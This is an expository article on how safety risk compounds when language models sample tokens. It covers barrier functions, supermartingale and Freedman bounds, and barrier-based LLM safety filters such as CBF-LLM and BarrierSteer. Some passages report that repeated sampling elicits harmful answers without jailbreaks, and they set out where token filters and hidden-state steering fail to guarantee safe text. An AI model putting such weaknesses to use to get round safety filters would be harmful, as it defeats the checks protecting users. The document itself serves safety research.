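# How the risk of a safety violation accumulates when language models sample their output: stochastic barrier and martingale bounds

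## What does a barrier guarantee promise, and what does sampling change?

Control engineers use barrier functions to prove that a machine stays inside a set of acceptable states. A barrier function assigns every state a number that is non-negative exactly when the state is acceptable. The proof relies on a condition on how that number changes at each step. Researchers have recently applied the method to large language models to keep generated text harmless. But language models normally pick each piece of text at random, so a guarantee that would hold forever in a deterministic system becomes a bound on the probability of a violation. That bound usually weakens as the text gets longer.

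### How a language model generates text

A language model works with tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The prompt and the tokens generated so far together form the prefix. At each step the model turns the prefix into a hidden state, a vector of some thousands of numbers. (It computes such a vector at every layer; the last one matters for the next token.) It then compares this vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, which gives every token a score, also called a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

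p(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

Here zᵥ is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a positive number that divides the scores before they become probabilities. A program called the decoder draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the prefix. The cycle repeats until the decoder draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

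Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the formula for a customer-support agent with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

| Token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| escalate case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
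| deny request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1 the agent denies the request about once in fifty draws, although that token has by far the lowest score. Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, and a higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely ones. Many decoders therefore drop the least probable tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

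In this loop, only the draw of the next token is random. Given the same prefix, weights and numerical conditions, the model computes the same probabilities every time. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to a dart thrown at a line of length 1, cut into pieces as long as the tokens' probabilities. The model sets the lengths of the pieces, and the throw itself carries no information about language. Generation is a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Here the state is the recent tokens that fit in the model's context window.

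### The guarantee without randomness

In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) simulate a four-legged robot that has to walk along a path one metre wide. They use the function h = 0.5² − y², where y is the robot's sideways distance from the centre line in metres. The function is positive on the path, zero at the edge and negative beyond it, so the safe set consists of the states with h ≥ 0. This set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves.

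To prove forward invariance one does not have to follow the robot's whole walk. It is enough that every single step satisfies

h(next) ≥ α h(now), for some fixed α between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two lines:

If h(x₀) ≥ 0, then h(x₁) ≥ α h(x₀) ≥ 0.
Repeating the argument gives h(xₖ) ≥ αᵏ h(x₀) ≥ 0 for every k.

The barrier value may shrink, but no faster than a geometric sequence that never drops below zero. The constant α sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. With α = 0.99, a robot 30 centimetres from the centre line may drift outward by less than 3 millimetres in its next step. With α = 0, it may go straight to the edge, as long as it stays on the path. Some papers, including *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), use 1 − γ in place of α, so a small γ is the cautious setting. A barrier function is called a *control* barrier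 function if some available control input always satisfies the condition. A safety filter can then replace a dangerous command with the nearest permissible one.

Applying this to a language model requires choosing what counts as the state. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden state, and trains a classifier to separate the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses. This classifier is the barrier function. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the text itself and requires that a harmful text remain harmful whatever follows it. Violations are therefore final, and a model that has printed dangerous instructions cannot undo the violation by apologising in the next sentence. A barrier on hidden states does not by itself make violations final, because its value can fall below zero and recover. The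 invariance proof also does not show that the barrier's sign tracks whether the text is harmful.

### What remains once the steps are random

Tran and colleagues describe the move from one hidden state to the next as a stochastic transition, because a token is sampled in between. From the same prefix, one draw may raise the barrier value and another may push it below zero. The next step is guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if every token with positive probability satisfies it.

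Cosner and colleagues replace the condition with a much weaker one, which requires only the *expected* value of h after the next step to be at least α h(now), possibly plus a constant. This condition can hold even when the next step may leave the safe set. Suppose h = 1, and the system stays at 1 with probability 0.999 and falls to −1, outside the safe set, with probability 0.001. The expected next value is 0.998, which is above the 0.99 required when α = 0.99. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead requires the original inequality to hold with a specified probability at each step.

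Either way, the guarantee that the system never leaves the safe set is replaced by an upper bound on the K-step exit probability, the chance that h falls below zero at some point within K steps. Cosner and colleagues derive their bound from martingale theory, which studies random processes whose expected next value has a known relation to the current one.

The finite K is essential. Cosner and colleagues point out that when disturbances have no maximum size, a system eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1, because a large enough shock will occur. Something similar holds for text. A finite context window allows only finitely many prefixes, so at a fixed positive temperature and without truncation, no token's probability can fall below some positive minimum. If some string of tokens counts as a violation wherever it appears, an endless text would therefore contain it with probability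 1. That might take an extremely long time, and real texts end, so it is more useful to ask how much risk accumulates over a given horizon, the number of steps for which one wants safety.

### Per-step risk and trajectory risk

The per-step violation probability, or hazard, is the chance that the next step is the first violation, given the history so far. The trajectory violation probability is the chance of at least one violation within the horizon.

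The hazard can vary enormously along a text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that no word may exceed five letters. A model can follow the rule easily until it reaches "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". The text still obeys the rule at this point, but almost every plausible continuation breaks it, so the hazard jumps towards 1.

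An exact identity connects the two probabilities, and it comes out of work on constrained decoding. A constrained decoder masks every forbidden token, setting its probability to zero, and rescales the rest so that they again add up to 1. If the hazard at step t is rₜ, the permitted tokens had a total probability of 1 − rₜ before masking, so the rescaling divides each of their probabilities by 1 − rₜ. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, multiply these factors over a whole text. The probability of a permitted text under masking equals its ordinary probability divided by the product of all the factors. Their interest is in answer formats such as JSON, but the algebra holds for any rule that a decoder can check token by token, provided that some permitted token always remains. Moving the product to the other side and adding up over all safe texts of n tokens gives

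trajectory risk = 1 − E[(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) ⋯ (1 − rₙ)]

where E is the average over histories drawn *with the unsafe tokens masked at each step*.

We can check the identity by hand on a small example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026). A model writes three digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the rule requires exactly one 1. A violation occurs as soon as the rule can no longer be met. Three of the eight equally likely strings comply, so the probability of no violation is 3/8.

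| Safe text | Chance under masking | Factors 1 − rₜ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1/4 | 1, 1, 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/2 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4 |

Weighting each product by its chance gives 1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/8, as it should.

An easy mistake is to generate text in the ordinary way, keep only the samples that turned out safe, and average the products over those. In the example, the three safe strings would then count equally, the average would be 5/12, and the trajectory risk would look like 58% when it is 62.5%. This error never overstates the risk, because low-hazard histories are over-represented among the safe samples.

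If the hazard is the same number ε at every step and after every safe history, the average has nothing left to do and the formula shrinks to the familiar one:

trajectory risk = 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

This requires the hazard to stay constant, but the tokens need not be independent, and in a language model they never are. If each step is 99.9% safe (ε = 0.001), a text of 100 steps has a 9.5% chance of a violation. The chance of no violation falls to 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, at 1,000 steps and to about one in 22,000 at 10,000 steps. Aboulalaâ applies the same formula to implausible tokens in general. If the unlikely tail of the vocabulary holds 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens avoids the tail with probability 0.97⁵⁰⁰, or about one in four million.

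These numbers show why a per-token safety figure that sounds excellent can be nearly useless for a long text. However, they depend entirely on the assumption of a constant hazard, and a real hazard can vary greatly, as in the earlier example of the word "mortg".

### Which randomness?

A statement such as "the model is unsafe 0.1% of the time" can refer to randomness in the prompts, in the tokens the decoder samples, or in the environment's responses to an agent.

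Prompts differ in how readily they lead to harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) assigns each query an elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given behaviour, and forecasts how large the highest of these probabilities will be once a model receives far more queries than its developers tested. The identity above holds for one prompt at a time, so the risk for a whole deployment is the trajectory risk averaged over the prompts that users send.

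Sampling tokens creates risk even when the prompt stays the same. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once by greedy decoding, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times at temperature 1, 74.0% produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Testing one answer per prompt mostly misses this risk. The formula for constant risk also applies to whole answers instead of tokens, and it is exact for repeated samples from a single prompt because the decoder draws each answer independently. Angell and colleagues also use it for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, and approximate the chance of at least one harmful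 output as 1. That chance is actually 63%, and 1 is the expected number of harmful outputs.

In agents, the environment is another source of randomness. An agent is a language model in a loop that turns its output into actions, such as a database query or a code edit, and feeds the results back into the prefix. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe an agent's run as an alternating chain of model outputs and environment responses, all of which influence what comes next. Fixing the decoder's random numbers does not make a run repeatable because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, it cannot keep a web page unchanged or prevent a timeout. Setting the temperature to zero does not make a run repeatable either. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the coding agent DeepSWE-preview ten times at temperature 0 on the same 500 programming tasks, and its success rate ranged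 from 18.2% to 21.4%. They attribute such differences to the environment and to the software that serves the model, where rounding and the way requests are grouped can slightly alter the computed scores.

The identity still applies when a model interacts with an environment. The history then includes the environment's responses, and a step may be an action instead of a token. However, the hazard is harder to calculate. The model provides the exact probability of every next token, so anyone who can identify the unsafe tokens can add up their probabilities to get the hazard. We have no such probabilities for what a website, a colleague or a live database will return.

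## How does a condition on one step bound the risk over a whole trajectory?

The product formula for trajectory risk requires the hazard after every possible history, and nobody can list all of these for a long text or a walking robot. Martingale methods require only a score W that measures how close the current state is to a violation, and a limit on how much W may rise on average in a single step. Together, these bound the risk over K steps.

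The score has to meet three conditions:

- W is never negative.
- W is at least 1 in every violating state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of W after the next step is at most W + c, where c ≥ 0 is a constant.

It then follows that

probability of a violation within K steps ≤ W(start) + cK.

### Ville's inequality

The proof starts with the case c = 0. The score is then a supermartingale, a random process whose expected next value is never above its present value. Kushner (1974), in *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability*, compares such a process to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. Suppose a gambler starts with $10, cannot borrow, and stops playing on reaching $100. Since no round is favourable, the gambler's average fortune never rises above $10. If the gambler reaches $100 with probability p, the average is at least 100p, because the fortune is never negative in the other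 outcomes. So 100p ≤ 10, and p is at most 10%.

The same argument for any non-negative supermartingale and any level λ gives Ville's inequality:

probability that W ever reaches λ ≤ W(start) / λ

The inequality does not depend on the number of rounds. It does require the ban on borrowing, since a gambler with unlimited credit could double the stake after every loss until a win came. With λ = 1, the inequality bounds the probability of ever reaching a violating state by W(start). The third condition has to hold only in safe states, because the values of W after the first violation do not affect this bound.

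If c is positive, W may drift upwards, and mathematicians call it a c-martingale. A small trick brings back the previous case. Add to the score an allowance for the steps still to come:

Mₖ = Wₖ + c(K − k)

At each step, W rises by at most c on average and the allowance shrinks by c, so M does not rise on average. M is also non-negative up to step K, and it is at least 1 whenever W is at least 1. Ville's inequality therefore applies to M, which starts at W(start) + cK.

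How good the bound is depends on the score. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, use a random walk on the whole numbers that goes up by one with probability 0.51, down by one with probability 0.49, and stays at 0 for good if it gets there. Let the walk start at 10, and count reaching 50 as a violation. The obvious score is W = x/50, which starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.0004 per step on average. The bound is then 24% for 100 steps and 60% for 1,000, and from 2,000 steps on it is vacuous. Abate and colleagues use a curved score instead:

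W(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)⁵⁰)

The expected change in W at each step is exactly zero, so W(10), about 38%, bounds the risk over any number of steps. W(10) is also the exact probability of ever reaching 50. The straight-line score still gives a smaller upper bound for horizons under about 450 steps.

Abate and colleagues point out that the true probability of escape always meets the conditions with c = 0. The method can therefore give an exact bound in principle, but the ideal score is the same probability we are trying to bound. For a language model, it would be the probability that the text turns out unsafe, given the prefix.

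### The union bound as a special case

The simplest score is 0 until a violation occurs and 1 from then on. Its expected increase at the next step is the hazard. If the hazard never exceeds ε, we can set c = ε, and since W(start) = 0, the risk over K steps is at most Kε. This is the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. For a hazard of 0.1% per step, the bound is 10% after 100 steps, close to the 9.5% given by the constant-hazard formula. After 1,000 steps, the bound is 100%, while the formula gives 63%.

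The union bound loses precision here because it uses the worst hazard at every step. In the earlier example of three random digits, exactly one of which must be a 1, the hazard is 0 at the first digit and at most 1/2 at the second and third. Applying a single cap of 1/2 to all three steps gives a useless bound of 1.5, when the true risk is 5/8. Averaging over all histories instead gives a probability of 1/4 that the first violation falls on the second digit and 3/8 that it falls on the third. These add up to exactly 5/8, because a text can have only one first violation.

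*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) notes that the union bound can be conservative over long trajectories and does not work in continuous time, where it would have to add up the risk at infinitely many moments. Martingale methods work in both discrete and continuous time. They can also use a graded score that rises as the text gets closer to a violation, whereas the 0-or-1 score gives the same value to a harmless text and a text one token away from a violation.

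### From Kushner to barrier certificates

Harold Kushner brought this reasoning into control engineering in the 1960s. His report from those years, *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls*, studies systems under continuous random disturbance. His score is a Lyapunov function V, a non-negative quantity similar to energy. If V does not rise on average, the probability that it ever reaches λ is at most V(start)/λ. Kushner wanted to compare feedback controls by how much each lowers this bound. He notes that the argument also works in discrete time.

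The report also shows that if some power Vⁿ does not rise on average either, the bound tightens to (V(start)/λ)ⁿ. For example, if V³ meets this condition, a bound of 10% becomes 0.1%. Kushner therefore looks for the largest power that meets it. In his 1974 article for economists, he stresses that a local calculation, made one step ahead, yields a result about whole paths. He adds that the bound can be an equality if we know only the one-step condition, so any improvement needs further information about the system.

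Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan (2019), in *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions*, trace how this became a method for certifying safety. The first stochastic barrier certificates covered an infinite horizon and required c = 0. Later work allowed a constant upward drift and obtained the linear bound for a finite time T. Santoyo and colleagues returned to a condition from Kushner's work in which the permitted drift depends on the state: W may rise at an average rate of at most b − aW, so the allowance shrinks as W grows. When a is at least b, the risk is at most

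1 − (1 − W(start)) e^(−bT)

For W(start) = 0 and bT = 1, this bound is 63% and the linear bound is 100%. An optimisation program finds W by searching for a polynomial that meets the conditions. To make the conditions easy to check, it writes the required expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative.

### The bound in terms of a barrier function

A barrier function h is high in safe states and a score W is low in them, so W has to turn h upside down. If h never exceeds some number B, then W = 1 − h/B is never negative, and it is above 1 whenever h is below zero. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, state the result as

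risk over K steps ≤ 1 − λ/B

with λ depending on which one-step condition the system meets:

| Condition on the expected next value of h | λ |
|---|---|
| at least α h(now), with α between 0 and 1 | αᴷ h(start) |
| at least h(now) − c | h(start) − cK |

The second row is the earlier bound with 1 − h/B in place of W. For the first row, Cosner and colleagues build a different supermartingale:

Mₖ = B/αᴷ − hₖ/αᵏ

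Dividing by αᵏ cancels the permitted shrinkage of h, so M does not rise on average. M is non-negative because h is at most B. When h falls below zero, M rises above B/αᴷ. Ville's inequality bounds the probability that this happens by M₀/(B/αᴷ) = 1 − αᴷ h(start)/B.

Since λ is never larger than h(start), the bound never falls below 1 − h(start)/B. For the robot on the one-metre path, h = 0.25 − y² and B = 0.25. If it starts 30 centimetres from the centre line, h(start) is 0.16 and the bound is at least 36%, no matter how short the walk is or how well the controller steers. No proof from the same condition could give a lower minimum, because a system that jumps at once to the centre line with probability 64%, and otherwise to just outside the path, meets the condition with c = 0 and has a risk of 36%.

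The factor αᴷ matters more over long horizons. Even from the best possible start, h(start) = B, the bound is 1 − αᴷ:

| α | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.999 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.99999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

In the deterministic case, α = 0.99 was a cautious choice. When the condition holds only on average, the same value guarantees almost nothing after a few hundred steps. Keeping the bound on the risk of a violation to 1% over 1,000 steps requires an α of about 0.99999 or more.

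The table contains the same numbers as the constant-hazard formula because a constant hazard is a special case of the one-step condition. Let h be 1 until a violation and 0 afterwards, counting 0 as unsafe. With a constant hazard ε, the expected next value of h is 1 − ε while h = 1, so α = 1 − ε, and the bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᴷ equals the true risk. Therefore, no general bound can be tighter without further assumptions.

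One such assumption is a push back towards safety. The 2023 paper by Cosner and colleagues covers systems in which the expected next value of h is at least αh + d. When d is positive, the factor α in the bound becomes α + d/B. With B = 1, α = 0.9 and d = 0.0999, the factor is 0.9999, and the bound over 1,000 steps from the best starting point is 9.5%. Without the push, it would be practically 100%. The theorem also bounds the probability of leaving the safe set by more than a chosen margin, which is useful when small violations matter less than large ones.

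The one-step condition concerns the average of h over the possible next states, but many controllers evaluate h at the average next state instead. For the robot, h falls with the square of the distance from the centre line, so random sideways scatter lowers the average of h by the variance of the scatter, even when the robot stays on course on average. Cosner and colleagues correct for this by subtracting 0.000548, a figure they estimated from 15 minutes of simulated walking. With α = 0.99, h may fall by an average of 0.0016 per step when the robot is 30 centimetres from the centre, and the correction is about a third of that. At 45 centimetres, the correction is larger than the permitted fall, so the robot has to steer inwards. In 50 simulated walks with each of three controllers, the corrected one produced the fewest and smallest violations.

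They also compared the bound with simulated failure rates for simpler systems, including an inverted pendulum and a point mass that its controller drives towards a wall. In 500 trials of the point mass, the bound was quite conservative. This is consistent with the examples above, where the bound is exact for systems that fail in one sudden jump, since most mechanical systems do not fail that way.

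### Limiting the size of a single step

The 2024 paper rules out sudden jumps by two extra assumptions. One is a number δ, the furthest that h can fall below its expected value in a single step. The other is a number σ², the largest variance that the next value of h can have, given the past. With these, Cosner and colleagues can use Freedman's inequality, a result from probability theory. Let a = λ/δ and v = Kσ²/δ², with λ as before. Then

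risk over K steps ≤ (v / (a + v))^(a + v) · eᵃ

This formula does not contain B, so h may be unbounded. The distance to an obstacle is a natural unbounded barrier function, and the Ville-based bound does not apply to it.

Freedman's inequality is itself an application of Ville's argument to a cleverly chosen process. In the case c = 0, let Sₖ be the total amount by which h has fallen short of expectations up to step k, in units of δ, and let Vₖ be the total variance so far, in units of δ². For any γ > 0, the process

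Qₖ = exp(γSₖ − (e^γ − 1 − γ)Vₖ)

is a supermartingale that starts at 1, provided that no single shortfall exceeds δ. A violation requires S to reach a, while V is at most v. Q must then be at least exp(γa − (e^γ − 1 − γ)v), and the probability of that is at most the reciprocal. The choice γ = ln((a + v)/v) makes the reciprocal as small as possible and gives the formula.

Suppose h(start) = 9, B = 10, c = 0, δ = 1 and σ = 0.2. Over 100 steps, a = 9 and v = 4, so the bound is (4/13)¹³ · e⁹, or about 0.18%. Ville's inequality gives 10%. The advantage does not last, however:

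| Steps | Freedman-based bound | Ville-based bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18% | 10% |
| 400 | 11.6% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 38.9% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 90.4% | 10% |

The two bounds cross at about 370 steps. Both are valid, so one can use whichever is smaller. Cosner and colleagues prove that their Freedman-based bound is at least as good whenever λδ ≥ σ²K and λ is at least about 2.6δ below B. The example fails the second condition, since λ is 9 and the limit is about 7.4, but the Freedman-based bound is still far lower at 100 steps. Cosner and colleagues describe their conditions as conservative.

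The bound depends heavily on δ. If a single step could leave h at −1 when its expected value was 9, δ would be 10. The bound over 100 steps would then be 12.6%, worse than Ville's, even with the variance unchanged. Whether a language model could benefit from this bound therefore depends on how far one token can move the barrier value.

To test the bound, Cosner and colleagues simulated a one-dimensional system, x(next) = 0.99x + noise, for up to 400 steps. They used three noise distributions, all with values between −1 and 1, and drew 1,000 samples for each. The bound stayed above the observed failure rates but was not tight. It was still much more informative than a worst-case analysis, which assumes the most harmful noise at every step. For this system, that analysis can guarantee only that x never falls below −100 if it starts above that. They also ran 5,000 trials of a simplified two-legged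 robot walking around an obstacle. The bound again stayed above the observed failure rates, and it tightened smoothly as the disturbances shrank.

### A separate score for every step

The linear bound uses one score and one drift allowance for the whole horizon. But the same state is less dangerous with two steps to go than with two hundred. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, therefore use a separate score Wᵢ for each number i of remaining steps. The average of Wᵢ₋₁ after the next step may exceed the present Wᵢ by at most a budget βᵢ. They prove that

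risk over K steps ≤ W_K(start) + β₁ + β₂ + … + β_K

The proof works backwards from the end of the trajectory. Let Rᵢ(x) be the exact risk from state x with i steps left. With no steps left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in a safe one, which is at most W₀. With i steps left, the risk from a safe state is the average of Rᵢ₋₁ over the next states. If Rᵢ₋₁ is at most Wᵢ₋₁ plus the budgets up to i − 1, then Rᵢ is at most Wᵢ plus the budgets up to i. Each score only has to approximate the exact risk for its own number of remaining steps, and a perfect approximation would need no budget.

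Mazouz and colleagues tested this on several small systems, including a two-dimensional one that multiplies its distance from the origin by 1.05 at every step and adds noise. Over 20 steps, a single polynomial score of degree 24 certified a safety probability of only 19%. Separate scores of degree 6 certified 89% and took 24 seconds to compute instead of 185. The paper gives the noise as N(0, 0.01). If 0.01 were the variance, the true safety probability could not exceed about 65%, so the 89% certificate can be right only if 0.01 is the standard deviation. In that case the system almost never fails within 20 steps, and most of the risk that the single score could not rule out came from its loose bound.

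The method needs one function per step, which is manageable for 20 steps and a state of two numbers. The largest systems tested had a state of four numbers, or six with a moving obstacle, and took up to 15 minutes for 10 steps.

### When the bound stops growing

With c = 0, the bound W(start) holds for all time. This is possible only if the system can settle somewhere safe. For example, the random walk from 10 has a risk below 1 of ever reaching 50 because it may hit 0 first and stay there.

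A text ends when the decoder draws the end marker. Suppose that each token brings a violation with probability 0.1% and a safe end with probability 1%. Let W be 1/11 while the text continues, 1 after a violation and 0 after a safe end. The expected value of W after the next token is 0.001 + 0.989/11, which is again 1/11, so the total risk is about 9.1%, with no limit on the text's length. The union bound ignores the chance that the text ends, so it would pass 100% after 1,000 tokens.

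Unbounded noise, as noted earlier, can rule out any all-time guarantee. Cosner and colleagues (2024) give an example that fits on one line:

x(next) = u + d, with d drawn from a standard normal distribution, and safe set |x| < 1

The controller can choose any u at every step, and the best choice is always u = 0, but d still lands outside the safe set about 32% of the time. The chance of staying safe for ten steps is about 2%, and the chance of staying safe forever is zero. No useful score with c = 0 exists for such a system, because W(start) would have to be at least 1. Santoyo and colleagues attribute to Kushner the general result that no supermartingale of the required kind exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish.

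### A false theorem about safety with probability one

For a few years, a published theorem seemed to avoid this limit. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) considers systems that move in continuous time under random noise. Its zero-control barrier function requires the average rate of change of h to be at least −h wherever h is positive, which is the continuous counterpart of requiring the expected next value to be at least αh. The theorem stated that a system meeting this condition stays in the safe set forever with probability 1.

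*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) disproved Clark's own theorem with a simple example. The example is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a fair random walk, with h(x) = x, so that the safe set is the non-negative numbers. The average rate of change of h is 0, which is at least −h whenever h is positive, so the condition holds. But Brownian motion does not stay positive. Starting at x = 1, it reaches zero by time 1 with probability 32% and by time 100 with probability 92%.

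The error was in an induction. Clark's proof divided time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a fixed level, alternately upwards and downwards, and established an inequality on each interval in turn. This covers all of time only if the crossing times tend to infinity. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often in any period immediately afterwards, however short. The listed crossing times therefore all coincide, and the induction never gets past that moment. So and colleagues name five later works that had used the false guarantee.

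They also showed what can be saved. A *reciprocal* barrier function, such as 1/h, grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. Clark had claimed safety with probability 1 for these functions too, using the same induction, and So and colleagues found a different proof that works. Translated back into terms of h, the repaired condition is

m − s²/h ≥ −h² κ(h)

Here m is the average rate of change of h, s measures the strength of the noise in h, and κ is an increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Unless the noise fades near the edge, the new term s²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero, and the controller must push the system back with unlimited force.

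A push that grows without limit near the edge keeps the system from reaching it only if the push grows fast enough. In the analysis by So and colleagues, the push is γs²/hᵖ. If p is below 1 and the noise does not fade, the system still reaches the edge with positive probability. For example, with noise of constant strength, a push proportional to 1/√h grows without limit near the edge, but the system can still reach it. If p is above 1, or if p = 1 and γ is at least 1/2, the system never reaches the edge.

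The repaired theorem requires a path without jumps, because its proof relies on the system reaching the edge of the safe set before leaving it. A process that moves in discrete steps, such as a text growing token by token, can jump over the edge. If we set the reciprocal barrier to infinity outside the safe set, its expected value at the next step is finite only if the probability of leaving on that step is zero.

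## What do barrier methods for language models prove about sampled text?

A single sampled token can move a text out of the safe set. A barrier method for language models can address this by testing every candidate token before sampling and removing those that break the barrier condition, or by altering the model's hidden state to change the token probabilities before sampling. Only testing the candidates gives a guarantee that holds whichever token is sampled, but that guarantee covers a classifier's score, and the classifier can be wrong about the text.

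### Testing every token before the draw

Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, treat the text itself as the state. They compute a score h for the text followed by each candidate token v, and keep the token only if

h(text + v) ≥ α h(text)

with α between 0 and 1, as in the deterministic condition. The decoder masks all other tokens, rescales the rest and draws. Miyaoka and Inoue want the text to sound positive, so they build h from a sentiment classifier. It is the probability that the text is positive, minus the probability that it is negative or neutral, whichever of the two is larger.

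Every token the decoder can draw satisfies the condition, so the two-line proof of forward invariance applies to each possible text. If the prompt's score h is non-negative, it stays non-negative with probability 1 at any length and temperature. The hazard of a negative score is zero after every history, so the risk of a negative score does not compound as the text grows.

*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) proves that, among all distributions that satisfy the condition with probability 1, the rescaled one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's own. This divergence is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different. If the removed tokens had a total probability of r, the divergence is −ln(1 − r), which is about 0.1 when the filter removes 10% of the probability and 4.6 when it removes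 99%.

The proof assumes that some token always passes. The program checks tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until 30 have passed. Neither paper proves that 30 tokens, or even one, will pass, although a control barrier function by definition requires that a permissible input always exists. The problem is most visible at α = 1, where the score is not allowed to fall. In the 2025 tests with Llama 3 8B, the filter at this setting rejected about 10,500 tokens per text of at most 30 tokens, and generation took 0.55 seconds per token instead of 0.11. One text ended in a string of hashtags. At α = 0.2, the filter rejected about 300 tokens per text and added only 0.02 seconds per token.

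The prompt also has to start with a safe score. If the score starts at −0.5 and α = 0.8, the condition allows −0.4 next, then −0.32, and so on, so the score can approach zero without ever reaching it. Miyaoka and Inoue used the first five tokens of 50 Reddit posts as prompts, choosing only posts for which the score was positive at the start but not after the unfiltered model's continuation.

Another weakness is that the classifier was trained on whole texts, but the filter applies it to unfinished ones. A strict filter may block "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", an example from the 2025 paper, at the third word. A variant of the method therefore drafts blocks of three tokens and tests the score only at the end of each block. When the decoder had two blocks to choose from, every finished text was positive. When it took the higher-scoring of two blocks without a filter, 30%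 of the finished texts were non-positive. But the score may be negative inside a block, so the guarantee holds only at the block ends.

Miyaoka and Inoue mention that one could relax the condition by letting each draw break it with some small probability. The risk would then accumulate again with each draw. With a tolerance of 1% per draw, the bound on the chance of a negative score within 30 tokens is 26%.

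### Steering the hidden state before the draw

BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, works on the hidden state at the model's 20th layer. The classifiers that serve as its barrier functions are small neural networks, four by default. Write xₜ for the hidden state at step t, and suppose first that there is only one barrier function h. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Compute h(xₜ). If it is non-negative, leave the hidden state alone.
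2. Otherwise, take the latest change, u₀ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, as the velocity of the hidden state, with one token as the unit of time.
3. Find the velocity u that is closest to u₀ and satisfies ∇h(xₜ)·u + η h(xₜ) ≥ 0.
4. Replace xₜ by the corrected state x′ₜ = xₜ₋₁ + u.
5. Let the remaining layers compute the token probabilities from x′ₜ, and draw the next token.

The gradient ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, and ∇h·u is the rate at which h changes when the hidden state moves with velocity u. The condition therefore requires a negative h to rise at a rate of at least η|h|, where η is the steering strength. Step 3 is a quadratic program, meaning that it minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. With one constraint it has an explicit solution:

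u = u₀ + m ∇h / |∇h|², with m = max(0, −η h(xₜ) − ∇h·u₀)

The number m is the amount by which u₀ falls short of the required rate. Suppose h is linear with a gradient of length 1, and the last token lowered its value from 0.2 to −0.3, so the velocity u₀ lowers h by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the condition requires h to rise by 0.03, so m is 0.53 and the correction raises h from −0.3 to 0.23. If the last token had instead lowered h from −0.3 to −0.5, the correction would raise it only to −0.25, which is still outside the safe set. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not bring the hidden state back inside.

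With several barrier functions, the default version first merges them into one:

H = −(1/κ) ln(exp(−κh₁) + exp(−κh₂) + …)

H never exceeds the smallest barrier value, so if H ≥ 0, all the barrier values are non-negative. The constant κ controls how closely H follows the smallest value. With four barriers and κ = 100, H is at most 0.014 below it. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues merge 14 barriers with κ = 0.01. If all 14 values are equal, H is 264 below them, so the set where H ≥ 0 can be far smaller than the set where all the barrier values are non-negative.

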